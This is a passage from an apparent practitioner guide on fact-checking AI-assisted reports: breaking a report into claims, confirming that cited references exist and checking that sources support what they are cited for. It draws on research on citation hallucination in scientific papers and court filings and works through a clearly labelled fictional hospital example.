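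Claimify extracts no claims from a sentence that has two possible meanings if the surrounding text does not settle which is right. A reviewer should send such a sentence back to the writer instead, because the client will still read it.

### Matching each citation to its claim

A citation at the end of a sentence may cover the whole sentence or only the last clause, and later sentences may rely on it without repeating it. Annotators following the guidelines in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) therefore also look for a sentence's citation in earlier paragraphs and in the reference list. In the hospital passage, "Hartley and Moss 2023" covers the two rates but not the 12,000 discharges or the £3,000. "This 15% reduction" also relies on that citation.

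*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for AI-written research reports, automates this step. Its software traces an uncited sentence to the earlier sentences it depends on and gives it their citations. In the paper's example, a report cites a source for solar cells with efficiencies above 45%. The software applies that citation to the later claim that this efficiency will reduce the land needed for solar farms. It finds no citation for a claim that the panels can survive a Category 4 hurricane, because that claim doesn't depend on any cited sentence.

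A borrowed citation is only a possible source for the claim. If a paper on laboratory efficiency doesn't mention land, the land claim is an inference and the reviewer should list it as reasoning. The hurricane claim is more worrying because the software verifies only claims with their own citation or a borrowed one, and this claim has neither. The software would probably skip the £3,000 for the same reason. The agent in *DeepResearchEval* (2026) doesn't skip uncited claims, because it searches for outside evidence on them too.

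In Han and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 found about 96% of the claims that human annotators had listed. But when it sorted claims into six types by the source of their support, it scored only 59% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. The smaller GPT-5-mini scored 69%. Newer models may do better, but a reviewer who uses software to draft the list should still decide personally which check each item needs.

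### Writing out the steps and the unstated premises

Each step towards a conclusion needs its own item, and so does each unstated premise the argument depends on. One way to find these premises is to suppose that everything on the page is true but the conclusion is false, then ask how that could happen. The opposite of each possibility you find is a premise. For example, the client's hospitals might readmit far fewer patients than the hospitals in the study, or might already plan discharges early. Something other than the programme might have caused the fall in the study. An avoided readmission might free a bed without cutting spending by £3,000, and the programme might cost more than it saves.

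The table lists the claims and premises in the hospital passage. An existence check means looking up the source to see whether it exists and matches the stated details. A support check means reading the cited passage to see whether it says what the document claims. Recomputation means deriving a result again from the original inputs.

| Claim | Kind | Check | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
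| Hartley and Moss published a study of readmissions in 2023 | Citation | Existence check | The publisher's record of the study |
| The study found that 30-day readmissions at regional hospitals fell from 18.0% to 15.3% after they adopted early-discharge planning | Citation | Support check | The study's results table |
| Readmissions at those hospitals did fall by that much | Fact | Comparison with independent records | Official statistics for the same hospitals and years |
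| A fall from 18.0% to 15.3% is a 15% reduction | Reasoning | Recomputation | The two rates |
| The client has 12,000 discharges a year | Fact | Comparison with independent records | The client's patient records |
| A 15% reduction would avoid 1,800 readmissions | Reasoning | Recomputation | The client's yearly number of readmissions |
| A readmission costs £3,000 | Fact | Comparison with independent records | The client's accounts or a published tariff |
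| Avoiding 1,800 readmissions at £3,000 each saves £5.4 million | Reasoning | Recomputation | The two figures |
| *Unstated:* early-discharge planning caused the fall | Reasoning | Test of the inference | Results from similar hospitals that did not adopt it |
| *Unstated:* the client's readmission rate equals the study's 18.0% | Reasoning | Comparison with independent records | The client's readmissions divided by its discharges |
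| *Unstated:* the client does not already plan discharges early | Reasoning | Comparison with independent records | The client's discharge policy and a sample of patient files |
| *Unstated:* each avoided readmission saves the full £3,000 | Reasoning | Test of the inference | The split between fixed and variable costs in the accounts |
| *Unstated:* the programme costs nothing to run | Reasoning | Comparison with independent records | A budget for the programme |

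The premise about the client's readmission rate is easy to miss because the passage never uses a rate for the client. It multiplies 15% by discharges, but a correct calculation would start from readmissions. Without the client's own rate, the writer would have to use the study's 18.0%. If the client's rate were actually 9%, the saving would be half the amount calculated with 18.0%, even if every other item on the list passed.

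### Automated lists and their faults

*FActScore* (2023) introduced a widely used way of automating such lists. A model splits a text into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and then compares each fact with a knowledge source such as Wikipedia. The score is a simple share:

score = atomic facts that the source supports / all atomic facts in the text

SAFE, a method from 2024, checks facts against Google Search results instead of a fixed source. According to *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), SAFE rewrites each fact to stand alone, checks that it is relevant, writes and runs search queries, and then decides whether the results support it. This is slow and expensive for a text with hundreds of facts.

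FActScore relies on three assumptions, all of which a consulting report can easily violate. *OpenFActScore* (2025) lists them: nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, every fact is equally important, and pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap.

The model that splits the text into claims can also add claims that the text doesn't contain. *FIZZ* (2024) gives an example in which a model split a sentence about the size of a "mass" above sea level and listed the fact "The mass is a noun", which came from its training.

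Another fault is splitting a text too finely. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, trained a small model to identify relations such as cause, comparison and attribution before splitting. It produced about 8 claims per text, compared with 23 for FActScore's prompt on the same base model. The final verdicts were also more accurate, with an average F1 of 71.8% compared with 65.5%.

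Splitting a text into separate claims can remove a condition that made a claim true. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, had four annotators examine 451 facts that SAFE had extracted. About 13% were incomplete, and half of those had lost a condition. For example, SAFE extracted the claim that the price of gold could drop by 20–50% or more, but left out the original answer's condition that demand for gold jewellery had disappeared. SAFE also missed an average of 1.24 links of time or cause per answer. To find such gaps, the researchers had three models look for them and followed up everything that any model flagged. This found 89% of the incomplete facts and 85% of the missing ones.

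*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) keeps the conditions but stores them separately from the core claim. The software records France's population as a core claim, with the year and the exclusion of overseas departments as qualifiers. A checker can then mark the year wrong without rejecting the population figure. The same layout works in a spreadsheet, where "30-day" and "regional" could go in their own column.

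But splitting does not always help. In the TriQua tests, models given short claims with the evidence attached did better when they judged each claim whole. For one model, F1 was 87.6% without splitting and 83.5% with TriQua, although for a larger model the gap was only 0.3 points. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting improved verdicts when each part had its own matching evidence and a reliable label, but otherwise could make no difference or make them worse. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) addresses this by rescoring the evidence for each part against the full claim. A human reviewer can do much the same by keeping the original sentence beside each item and checking the evidence against both.

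A list of claims can also be accurate item by item and still miss what the text implies. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) tested whether evaluators could tell accurate summaries of books and television episodes from misleading versions with the events rearranged. In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and she later goes out with John. If the outing comes first, it seems to have provoked the violence, although every statement is still true. FActScore scored 50.5%, where 50% is chance, and the best evaluator, GPT-4o-mini reading the whole text, scored 64.2%. Current models would probably do better on whole texts, but no model can detect a misleading order if it is given only one statement at a time.

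*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, accepts as a limit that splitting a text into claims may preserve its truth but not what readers infer from it. The survey found no criterion that guarantees even that the truth is preserved. After listing the claims, a reviewer should therefore reread each paragraph and add an item for anything it implies. For example, "After adopting early-discharge planning" states only when readmissions fell, but most readers will think it explains why.

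Automated lists also leave claims out. In Metropolitansky and Larson's tests, which used GPT-4o, Claimify covered 88% of the verifiable elements in the sentences, while an older method, VeriScore, covered 56%. A claim missing from the list won't be checked, so a reviewer should compare the list with the document before starting the checks.

### Ranking the items by consequence

The hospital passage has two sentences and produces thirteen items, so a long report could produce hundreds. *Position*, a paper on evaluating legal AI (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026), offers a test for choosing among them. A claim is consequential if whether it is true or false would plausibly affect what the reader does, such as when to file an appeal or whether to seek help. A definition is consequential only if the advice depends on it. Whether a claim is consequential also depends on the reader, because a lawyer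 would look up a doubtful deadline that a member of the public might accept.

The hospital group is deciding whether to pay for early-discharge planning. It would not get the estimated saving if planning did not cause the reduction, or if the group already does this planning. Halving either the readmission rate or the cost per readmission would halve the saving. The year of the study matters less, since a real study from 2022 would support the estimate just as well. A wrong year is still worth noting because it may be a sign that the citation is invented.

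Items that others depend on should come early. If the study does not exist, there is nothing to read for the support check, and the two rates need a new source before anyone spends time on the calculation.

An unweighted score hides these differences. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) generated answers to 6,733 queries, then falsified or removed the most important piece of information in each answer. For example, an answer might say that the solar system has nine planets but get everything else right. On questions with a single answer, falsifying the key claim lowered the average FActScore only from 82.6% to 76.6%. Removing it left the score almost unchanged, at 82.8%.

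The researchers then had a model label each claim as vital, okay or less important. The share of vital claims that had support fell from 72.8% to 48.7% when the key claim was false. A stricter rule, which flags any answer with at least one unsupported vital claim, caught 89.5% of the falsified answers. It also flagged 45.0% of the unaltered ones, some of which may have contained real errors. Labelling was harder for open-ended requests such as a biography, where more than a third of the claims counted as vital. A reviewer can more easily rank the claims in a consulting report if it makes a clear recommendation to rank them against.

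Ranking should also cover what the document leaves out. *Beyond Precision* (2026) starts from facts in outside sources, weights them by relevance and importance, and measures how many the text contains. Before opening the draft, a reviewer can do a rougher version of this by listing what the client would need to know. For a savings estimate, that list would include the cost of the programme, which is missing from the hospital passage.

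### Why "verified" is not enough as a label

If the reviewer's spreadsheet has a single column headed "verified", someone might tick the £5.4 million because 1,800 multiplied by £3,000 is £5.4 million. The partner might then conclude from the tick that the client will save that much, although nobody has checked either input.

In a legal example from Taranukhin and Shwartz, a user who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. The answer is yes, and it cites a real federal rule that sets a 30-day limit for ordinary civil cases. But the next paragraph of that rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. The researchers wrote six such answers, each confidently stating a default rule. All six passed a check of whether their sources existed and were on topic, but five failed a check of whether the law supported the answer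 on the user's facts. The researchers chose difficult questions, so the result doesn't estimate how often real systems fail.

Their remedy is a "claim ledger" that links each consequential claim to the exact place in its source. Each link gets one of seven labels: direct support, support by inference, partial support, contradiction, silence on the point, out of scope, or unsettled law. The 30-day answer would get "partial support" because the rule supports a narrower claim.

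*CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, records separately whether the cited source supports a claim and whether the evidence as a whole supports it. A claim taken from the satire about computer-powering bees would be supported by its cited source but not by the wider evidence. *CompareDR* also has a label for insufficient material, so a claim is not marked as contradicted just because the checker could not obtain its source.

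A single accuracy figure for a detection tool can also hide poor results on some types of hallucination. Xu and colleagues' detector was right 89.1% of the time about whether a text contained a hallucination. But its F1 score was 36% for facts the model had recalled wrongly and 27% for facts the model had confused or misinterpreted, and the detector often labelled both "no hallucination".

The £5.4 million row for the hospital passage should read "multiplication correct; number of readmissions wrong; cost per readmission not checked". This takes a few seconds longer to write than "verified", but the partner can see what still needs work.

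## Checking that cited sources exist

The first row of the reviewer's table contains the claim that Hartley and Moss published a study of readmissions in 2023. Two surnames and a year are too little to search for, so the reviewer starts with the full entry in the report's reference list. Suppose the entry reads as follows (the journal is made up too).

> Hartley, J. and Moss, P. (2023). "Early-discharge planning and 30-day readmissions in regional hospitals." *Journal of Regional Hospital Operations*, 41(2), 118–127.

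The entry also gives a DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code that a publisher registers for a single paper and that links to the paper's web page. If the report has no reference list, the reviewer should first ask the writer for these details.

The reviewer copies the authors, year, title, journal, volume, pages and DOI into separate columns, then looks the paper up twice, once by DOI and once by exact title. Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar offer free title searches. Both lookups should lead to the same record, and every field in the citation should match it. If there is a mismatch, the journal's contents page will often settle the question.

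| Lookup | Result in this example | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| DOI | A paper on hip fractures by other authors | The DOI works but belongs to another paper |
| Exact title | No match | The paper is invented, or the database does not hold it |
| Authors | A P. Moss has written about hospital discharge | One author may be real, which does not make the paper real |
| Volume 41, issue 2, page 118 | The middle of an article on nurses' rotas | The entry is false |

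Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, a test set and checking tool for scientific references, write the rule as a product:

S = title × authors × identifier × venue × year

Each term is 1 if the field matches the record and 0 otherwise, so a single mismatch makes S zero and the tool labels the reference fake. The tool is strict about titles but accepts different ways of writing a name. It also allows a different year or venue when a paper first appeared as a preprint, a version that researchers post before peer review.

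When a check adds up separate scores for the title, authors and year, a correct field can make up for a wrong one. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) scores references out of 100, with 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year, and counts 80 as a confirmed match. A reference with a real title, the right year and invented authors would score 80. That may be acceptable for estimating an error rate over tens of thousands of references, but not for checking a report that goes to a client.

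The product rule has the opposite fault of rejecting many references to real papers. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) examined 2,793 AI-written BibTeX references and found every field correct in only 50.9%. Many of the errors were missing issue numbers, missing DOIs or shortened author lists. A mismatch should therefore prompt a closer look before any verdict. CiteTracer, the tool in *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026), labels a reference "potential" when there is too little evidence either way. The fabricated references it caught averaged 2.24 distinct errors, so an entry with several wrong fields deserves more suspicion than one with only a wrong page number.

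In a court citation such as "995 F.2d 348", the numbers give the volume and first page in a series of court reports, so they work like a DOI, and the case name works like a title. The nonprofit Free Law Project runs a free tool, Citation Lookup, that opens the case at a given citation. According to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), the tool looks up only the first citation in a pasted passage, so the others remain unchecked even if a real case appears. A version for developers checks every citation in a brief against more than 18 million citations.

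### References that pass a partial check

Misdirected identifiers like the DOI in the example also occur in real papers. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) classified 100 fabricated citations from papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. One citation listed five researchers, a paper on "efficient few-shot learning" and an identifier from the preprint server arXiv. The identifier led to a real paper with a different title and different authors. A reviewer who clicked the link without comparing these details might have accepted the citation.

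*Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a model on the bibliographic details of 50 publications. The model gave a DOI for 12 of them, and all 12 were wrong. Eight did not resolve, which anyone testing the link would notice, but four opened the records of other works.

Real authors can also appear beside an invented title. Another citation in Ansari's set named nine researchers who did publish together in 2020, but gave a false title, volume, issue and page range. A specialist who recognized the names would probably have been reassured, but familiar names are poor evidence that a paper exists. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* that real people named in invented references tended to be prominent, with 68.8% more publications than those named in comparable real references.

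Some citations combine details from two real sources. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives an example from a Pennsylvania case, in which a lawyer cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with a database number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*. Searching by either name or number would turn up a real case, so the error shows only when the two results are compared.

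A model can also change the details of a real paper to fit a request. Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for peer-reviewed journal articles on computer science topics where most of the important papers appeared at conferences. With little or no reasoning, 66–75% of the models' suggestions were real conference papers or preprints, which broke the restriction. With more reasoning, that share fell to 13–26%, but the models more often invented an article or presented a conference paper as an article in a journal that never published it. The journal name is therefore especially worth checking when the request was for "peer-reviewed sources only".

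Finding the same reference elsewhere doesn't prove that it is real. Ansari traced one invented computer vision paper to the reference list of an early version of another paper, whose authors later corrected it. He suggests that a model learned the false reference from that list. Zhao and colleagues' software accepts a reference if Google Scholar shows several papers citing the same title, so an invented reference could pass if enough papers have copied it.

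Searching a legal database for an invented case may also return a real decision, because judges quote invented cases in the decisions that condemn them. Lexis, a commercial legal database, is adding a notice to such decisions to warn that they contain citations that may be invalid, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The reviewer should open the result and check that it is the cited case rather than a decision mentioning it.

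The reviewer also needs to find the source independently. The invented *Varghese* decision comes from *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the first well-known case of AI-invented citations in court. When the opposing side and the judge questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted what appeared to be copies of the opinions. ChatGPT had written those too, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of court decisions involving AI hallucinations. A PDF supplied by the person who wrote the draft, or by the model that helped, therefore needs checking too.

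### Real sources that look invented

A failed search often has an innocent explanation. Zhao and colleagues searched for the titles of 111 million references from four collections of scientific papers, and the first search failed to match 4.9% of them. Removing references to non-academic sources cut this to 2.33%, and correcting titles that the software had extracted badly cut it to 1.54%. These two steps removed more than two-thirds of the failures before the researchers tried Google Scholar. A consulting report will probably produce more false alarms than a scientific paper, because it cites tariffs, government reports and company accounts that academic databases don't hold. Checkers can look for these on the website or in the archive of the body that issued them.

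Even a careful matching procedure flags some real references as hallucinated. Naser had a model with web search look for 75 references that his software had classified as hallucinated, and the model found that eight were real.

*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing education research, sets a sensible standard of proof. The researchers could not match the titles of 239 references automatically. They called a reference hallucinated only if repeated manual searches failed and they could show that some of its details were fabricated. A missing author or venue did not count if the remaining details were right and identified the work. In the hospital example, the different article on page 118 is evidence of fabrication, but the failed title search alone is inconclusive.

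Some court decisions are hard to find without a subscription. Practice Source's *Two Solutions for Hallucinated Citations to Unpublished Cases* gives the example of "2022 WL 4637582", a number that the commercial database Westlaw assigned to an unpublished opinion. A reader without Westlaw can't easily tell whether the number refers to a real case. The reviewer can try the court's own records or ask someone with access. Until the case is confirmed or ruled out, the reviewer should write "not found" rather than "invented".

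Web links fail for ordinary reasons too. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) use the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to distinguish invented addresses from those of pages that have since disappeared. An archived copy shows that the page once existed. They count an address with no archived copy as hallucinated, although the archive is incomplete and may have missed the page. They set aside addresses that returned an "access forbidden" error, because publishers often block automated requests. When they tried such addresses in a real browser, 99.7% worked.

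People also make citation errors without AI. Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) describes a study of millions of legal filings from 2015 to 2025. About 6% of the citations were defective throughout the period, and the researchers found no spike after generative AI arrived. One false citation in Charlotin's database, in *Gharavi v. Google*, came from the legal research service Bloomberg Law. The court accepted that the error was inadvertent and refused to impose sanctions.

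Sobel, Liu and Park argue that courts should not treat an error differently because AI produced it. This makes sense for a judge, who can't use the citation either way, but a reviewer still benefits from knowing whether a faulty citation refers to a real source. If someone has swapped two digits in a page number, the reviewer can correct them and the source can again support the claim. If the source does not exist, the claim has no support, and the reviewer should also be more suspicious of everything else the same person or tool supplied.

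### How often models invent references

The clearest comparison over time comes from law, where Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. Each model had been the default for free users, so people without a lawyer were likely to use it. The requests were for documents like those in which courts had found invented citations. The researchers checked more than 8,000 case citations against Westlaw and CourtListener, Free Law Project's collection of court opinions. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or its name did not match its place in the court reports.

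The rate of invented citations fell from about 25% with early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% with a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. The increase is statistically significant (p = 0.001). If errors occur independently, a brief with 15 citations would have a 17% chance of containing at least one invented citation at the GPT-4o rate and a 64% chance at the GPT-5.1 rate.

Newer models also put more citations in each document and cited less famous cases. The typical case that GPT-3.5 cited had itself been cited more than 500 times, compared with as few as 105 times for GPT-4o. Lesser-known cases may strengthen an argument, but a lawyer is less likely to know from memory whether they exist. Lawyers can therefore have more checking to do even when the error rate falls.

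Naser asked ten models for academic references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI, without requiring them to search. He checked 69,557 references against three databases. The share he could not confirm ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, though these shares include some real papers that the databases missed. Newer models did not always give better references. GPT-5-mini did much better than the older GPT-4o-mini (45.3%), but Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than Haiku 3.5 (48.8%).

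Every model invented more references when Naser asked for "recent and influential" work than when he asked for "seminal and foundational" work, probably because training data contains fewer mentions of recent papers. When he asked the same questions without requesting references, none of the models produced a formal reference, which fits Naboulsi's finding that requests for citations encourage fabrication.

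When at least three models cited the same work, it was real 95.6% of the time. A reviewer could use this agreement to decide which references to look up first. It can't replace the lookup, because some of the agreed references still failed, and models that learned from the same false reference may repeat it.

Giving the model real records to choose from prevents far more invented references than asking it to be careful. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) gave models lists of papers to cite from, and in the first round at most 1.2% of any model's citations matched none of the papers shown. Claude Haiku 4.5, the worst performer in Naser's audit, had a rate of 0.36% in this study. The two studies set different tasks, so the gap between their results doesn't measure the exact benefit of retrieval, but it is too large to ignore. A firm that wants fewer invented references should have the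 model cite from a library of real ones.

A model with web access can still make up a web address. Rao and colleagues tested ten systems that cite web pages, including two "deep research" agents, which run many searches and write a long report. Depending on the system, 3% to 13% of the addresses were hallucinated, and 5% to 18% did not work. The two agents together hallucinated 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for the eight simpler search systems.

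Almost all of this difference came from one agent, which makes the comparison weaker evidence against deep research in general. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agent invented 13.3% of its addresses, while OpenAI's invented 3.5%, a lower rate than most of the simpler systems. Google's agent also cited more addresses, about 113 per report compared with about 41 for OpenAI's. At these rates, a report from Google's agent would contain about 15 invented addresses on average, and one from OpenAI's would contain one or two.

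About two-thirds of the dead links from OpenAI's agent had once been real pages, which suggests that the agent found them in an out-of-date index. None of the dead links from four of OpenAI's simpler search systems had ever been archived, so those systems may have been making up addresses rather than copying them from search results.

Rao and colleagues then gave three models a small program, urlhealth, that tests each address and looks for an archived copy. The share of non-working links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The weaker GPT-5-nano ran the same program but kept proposing addresses that the program had already flagged, in some cases for up to 14 rounds. The tool leaves 10–20% of addresses unclassified, mostly because of paywalls and blocked requests, and a working address may still lead to the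 wrong page. Removing the dead links gives a person more time to compare titles and authors.

All of these models are older than the leading ones of late 2026. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested newer models on a related weakness. Each question showed a passage from a court opinion and asked which of several holdings (the legal rulings in a case) the passage was citing. In 1,670 questions, the right holding was missing and the correct answer was "none". Gemini 3.8 Flash still chose a holding in 37.8% of these, the lowest rate among six text-generating models, which included Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. These were mostly small, cheap models with reasoning set low, and choosing a wrong holding is a different error from inventing a case. But the results show that some late-2026 models still often supply an authority when none fits.

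### What expert reviewers let through

Three to five researchers had reviewed each of the NeurIPS papers in Ansari's study. GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers, and its staff confirmed 100 fabricated citations in 53 papers. Ansari then sorted these citations by their most obvious fault.

| Main fault | Share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
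| Total fabrication | 66% | Invented authors, title, venue and identifiers |
| Partial corruption | 27% | A mixture of real and invented details |
| Hijacked identifier | 4% | A working identifier for a different paper |
| Placeholder | 2% | Unfinished text, such as "Firstname Lastname" |
| Plausible title | 1% | A title that suits the field but matches no work |

Ansari argues that the citations got through because each combined several kinds of deception, and reports that 100% of them had more than one fault. But he gave every citation both a main and a secondary category, so that figure reflects his method as much as the citations. Some of the fakes were also crude. One listed its authors as "John Smith and Jane Doe", and another still contained the words "Firstname Lastname". The simplest explanation is that reviewers did not look up the references. Peer reviewers mostly judge a paper's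 argument and results, and they may assume that the authors have read what they cite.

The scanned NeurIPS papers may contain more fabricated citations than GPTZero's tool found. Shi and colleagues tested the tool on 2,967 fake references, and it flagged about 72% of them. If it missed the same share at NeurIPS, the scanned papers would have contained nearly 140 fabricated citations, although the tool or the mix of errors may have differed from those in the test.

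Newer tools find more. CiteTracer flagged 796 of 807 fabricated citations from submissions that another AI conference, ICLR 2026, had rejected without review, and marked the other 11 as "potential". Conference chairs had already identified these citations as fabricated, so the result gives the tool's recall on known fakes and does not show how often it would wrongly flag real ones. An AI agent that Liu, Stammbach and Henderson tested also caught every non-existent case in an earlier version of their benchmark, according to Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*

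Zhao and colleagues estimated how common hallucinated references are across science. They treated the share of unmatched references before language models became common as the normal error rate and attributed the later excess to hallucination, without trying to prove that individual references were invented. By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on the biology server bioRxiv, 0.27% in the journal archive PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, a server for social science and law. They estimate that these four collections gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued for the rest of the year.

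About 78.8% of the invented references in arXiv submissions got past its moderators, who do not systematically check reference lists. Zhao and colleagues also tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained.

Most of the affected NeurIPS papers had only one or two invented references, scattered among real ones, so checking a few at random is likely to miss them. If a report has 50 references and two are invented, a reviewer who looks up ten at random has a 64% chance of missing both. Looking up all 50 is tedious, but software can do the first pass and a person can then check the mismatches.

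### Invented citations in court

In *Mata*, a personal injury claim against an airline, the lawyers' filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist. Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He penalized them partly for standing by the cases after others had questioned them. Charlotin's database includes an earlier incident, an Australian appeal from the previous month in which a man representing himself cited fictitious authorities.

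Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started the database in April 2025. It had 712 cases in December 2025 (Ochsner, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*), 2,184 on 10 October 2026 (according to the legal AI company Vaquill), and 2,334 by 23 November (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most of the cases involve people without a lawyer, but Hicks puts the number involving licensed lawyers at more than 800. A separate UK list reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

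The total can only rise, so it doesn't show that the number of cases per quarter has recently fallen. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better models and tools. Lawyers may also be checking more carefully, and some recent decisions may not have reached the database yet.

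Charlotin includes a case only if a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, apart from a few decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Many entries list the AI tool only as "implied", because nobody established which tool the person had used. Coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to obtain.

The database therefore counts only errors that somebody noticed and a judge wrote about. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, the court issued a warning without establishing whether the brief contained hallucinations. Charlotin ran the brief through his own citation checker and found at least two. Nobody knows how many filings contain invented cases that neither the opponent nor the judge looked up. Sobel, Liu and Park found no spike, but the number could still be large, because an increase of a few tenths of a percentage point would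 be hard to detect when 6% of citations were already defective. Zhao and colleagues could detect increases of that size in science because the normal error rate there was lower and steadier.

Each entry also records the kind of error. "Fabricated" covers cases and exhibits that do not exist, "false quotes" covers words that the source does not contain, and "misrepresented" covers real material that the party described wrongly. Another category covers outdated law, such as a decision that a higher court has overturned. *Mata* has entries under the first three, including seven for misrepresented cases. By Demir's count, 933 of the 2,203 matters then in the database involved a real authority that did not support the point it was cited for, and those citations would pass an existence check.

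## Checking that a source supports the claim it is cited for

The Hartley and Moss reference failed the existence check, so there is no page to read. Suppose the consultant instead cites page 212 of Lind and Okafor (2016), a study that is also fictional but exists for the purposes of this example, and leaves the sentence unchanged: "Regional hospitals cut 30-day readmissions from 18.0% to 15.3% after adopting early-discharge planning." The reviewer opens page 212 and finds the following passage.

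> "At the nine hospitals, 30-day readmissions among patients aged 65 and over fell from 18.0% in 2012 to 15.3% in 2014, after early-discharge planning began. Two hospitals also opened community clinics in 2013, which may explain part of the fall."

A reviewer in a hurry might accept the citation at this point because the topic and both figures match. A proper support check compares each part of the claim with the passage.

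| Part of the claim | Report | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures | 18.0% to 15.3% | 18.0% to 15.3% | Same |
| Patients | All patients | Patients aged 65 and over | Report too broad |
| Hospitals | Regional hospitals in general | Nine hospitals | Report too broad |
| Date | None | 2012 to 2014 | Date missing from report |
| Strength | Hospitals "cut" readmissions | Readmissions fell, perhaps partly because of new clinics | Report too strong |

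The study supports a narrower claim than the report makes, so the reviewer should record "partial support". The difference matters to the client because its 12,000 discharges include younger patients, and the passage has no figures for them.

### Reading the cited passage

It helps reviewers to write down what a passage would need to contain to support the claim before they open the source, so that they don't accept it just because it covers the right topic. They should also read the source itself rather than its abstract or an AI summary, which may leave out important conditions.

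Quotations are the quickest part to check, because the words are either in the source or not. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) describes a court filing that quoted *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* for the statement that a lawyer's duty to supervise "is nondelegable". The case is real and the filing gave the right volume and page, but the opinion does not contain the quotation.

Smaller changes to a quotation are harder to see. To test checking software, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson took a quotation about a dispute that "falls within those carve-outs" and changed it to "resides within those exclusions". The meaning is nearly the same, but readers expect quoted words to be exact, and a legal argument may depend on the exact wording. People make such mistakes too. One brief written before lawyers had language models quoted "jurisdiction over all" where the source had "jurisdiction of all".

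The reviewer can search the source for a few distinctive words from the quotation. If the search fails, the reviewer should still read the page, because scanning errors and square brackets can hide a real match. If the search succeeds, the reviewer should read the sentences around the quotation, because a judge may be summarizing the losing side's argument, or a researcher may be stating a hypothesis that the results later contradicted.

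The pinpoint is the exact page or paragraph that a citation refers to. If the cited page doesn't support the claim, the right passage may be a few pages away, in which case the reviewer only has to correct the pinpoint. The reviewer needs to search the whole source before concluding that it doesn't support the claim. The reviewer's table should therefore distinguish "not on the cited page" from "not in the source".

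A citation to a long document should go back to the writer if it lacks a pinpoint, such as a page or paragraph number. In an Ohio case that Liu, Stammbach and Henderson mention, a federal court warned a lawyer that it would disregard case citations that lacked pinpoints.

The strength of a claim often depends on its verb. A company that is testing or has invested in a technology is not necessarily using it, and a programme "associated with" lower costs has not necessarily reduced them.

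An official source can be out of date even if it is still in print. Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, tested AI tools on questions about unemployment insurance. One tool cited a real section of Michigan's legal code to show how the state calculates weekly benefits. The section is still in the code, but the method it describes applies only to benefit years that began before October 2000.

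A source's scope is the people, places and conditions it applies to. To check that a claim stays within that scope, the reviewer can ask whether the source's author would accept the claim as written. Lind and Okafor would probably object to "regional hospitals" because they studied only nine.

### Legal warrant

A passage can say exactly what a document claims and still be the wrong source for it. A dissenting judge's opinion may state a rule clearly, for example, but the court did not adopt it. Taranukhin and Shwartz argue that a legal claim needs "warrant", which they define as a relation between three things:

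W(c, a, k)

Here c is the claim, a is the authority cited for it, and k is the legal context, including the place, the court, the date and the stage of the case. The claim has warrant if the authority meets all five conditions in the table. The examples from outside law illustrate how the idea could apply in other fields.

| Condition | Failure in a legal document | Similar failure elsewhere |
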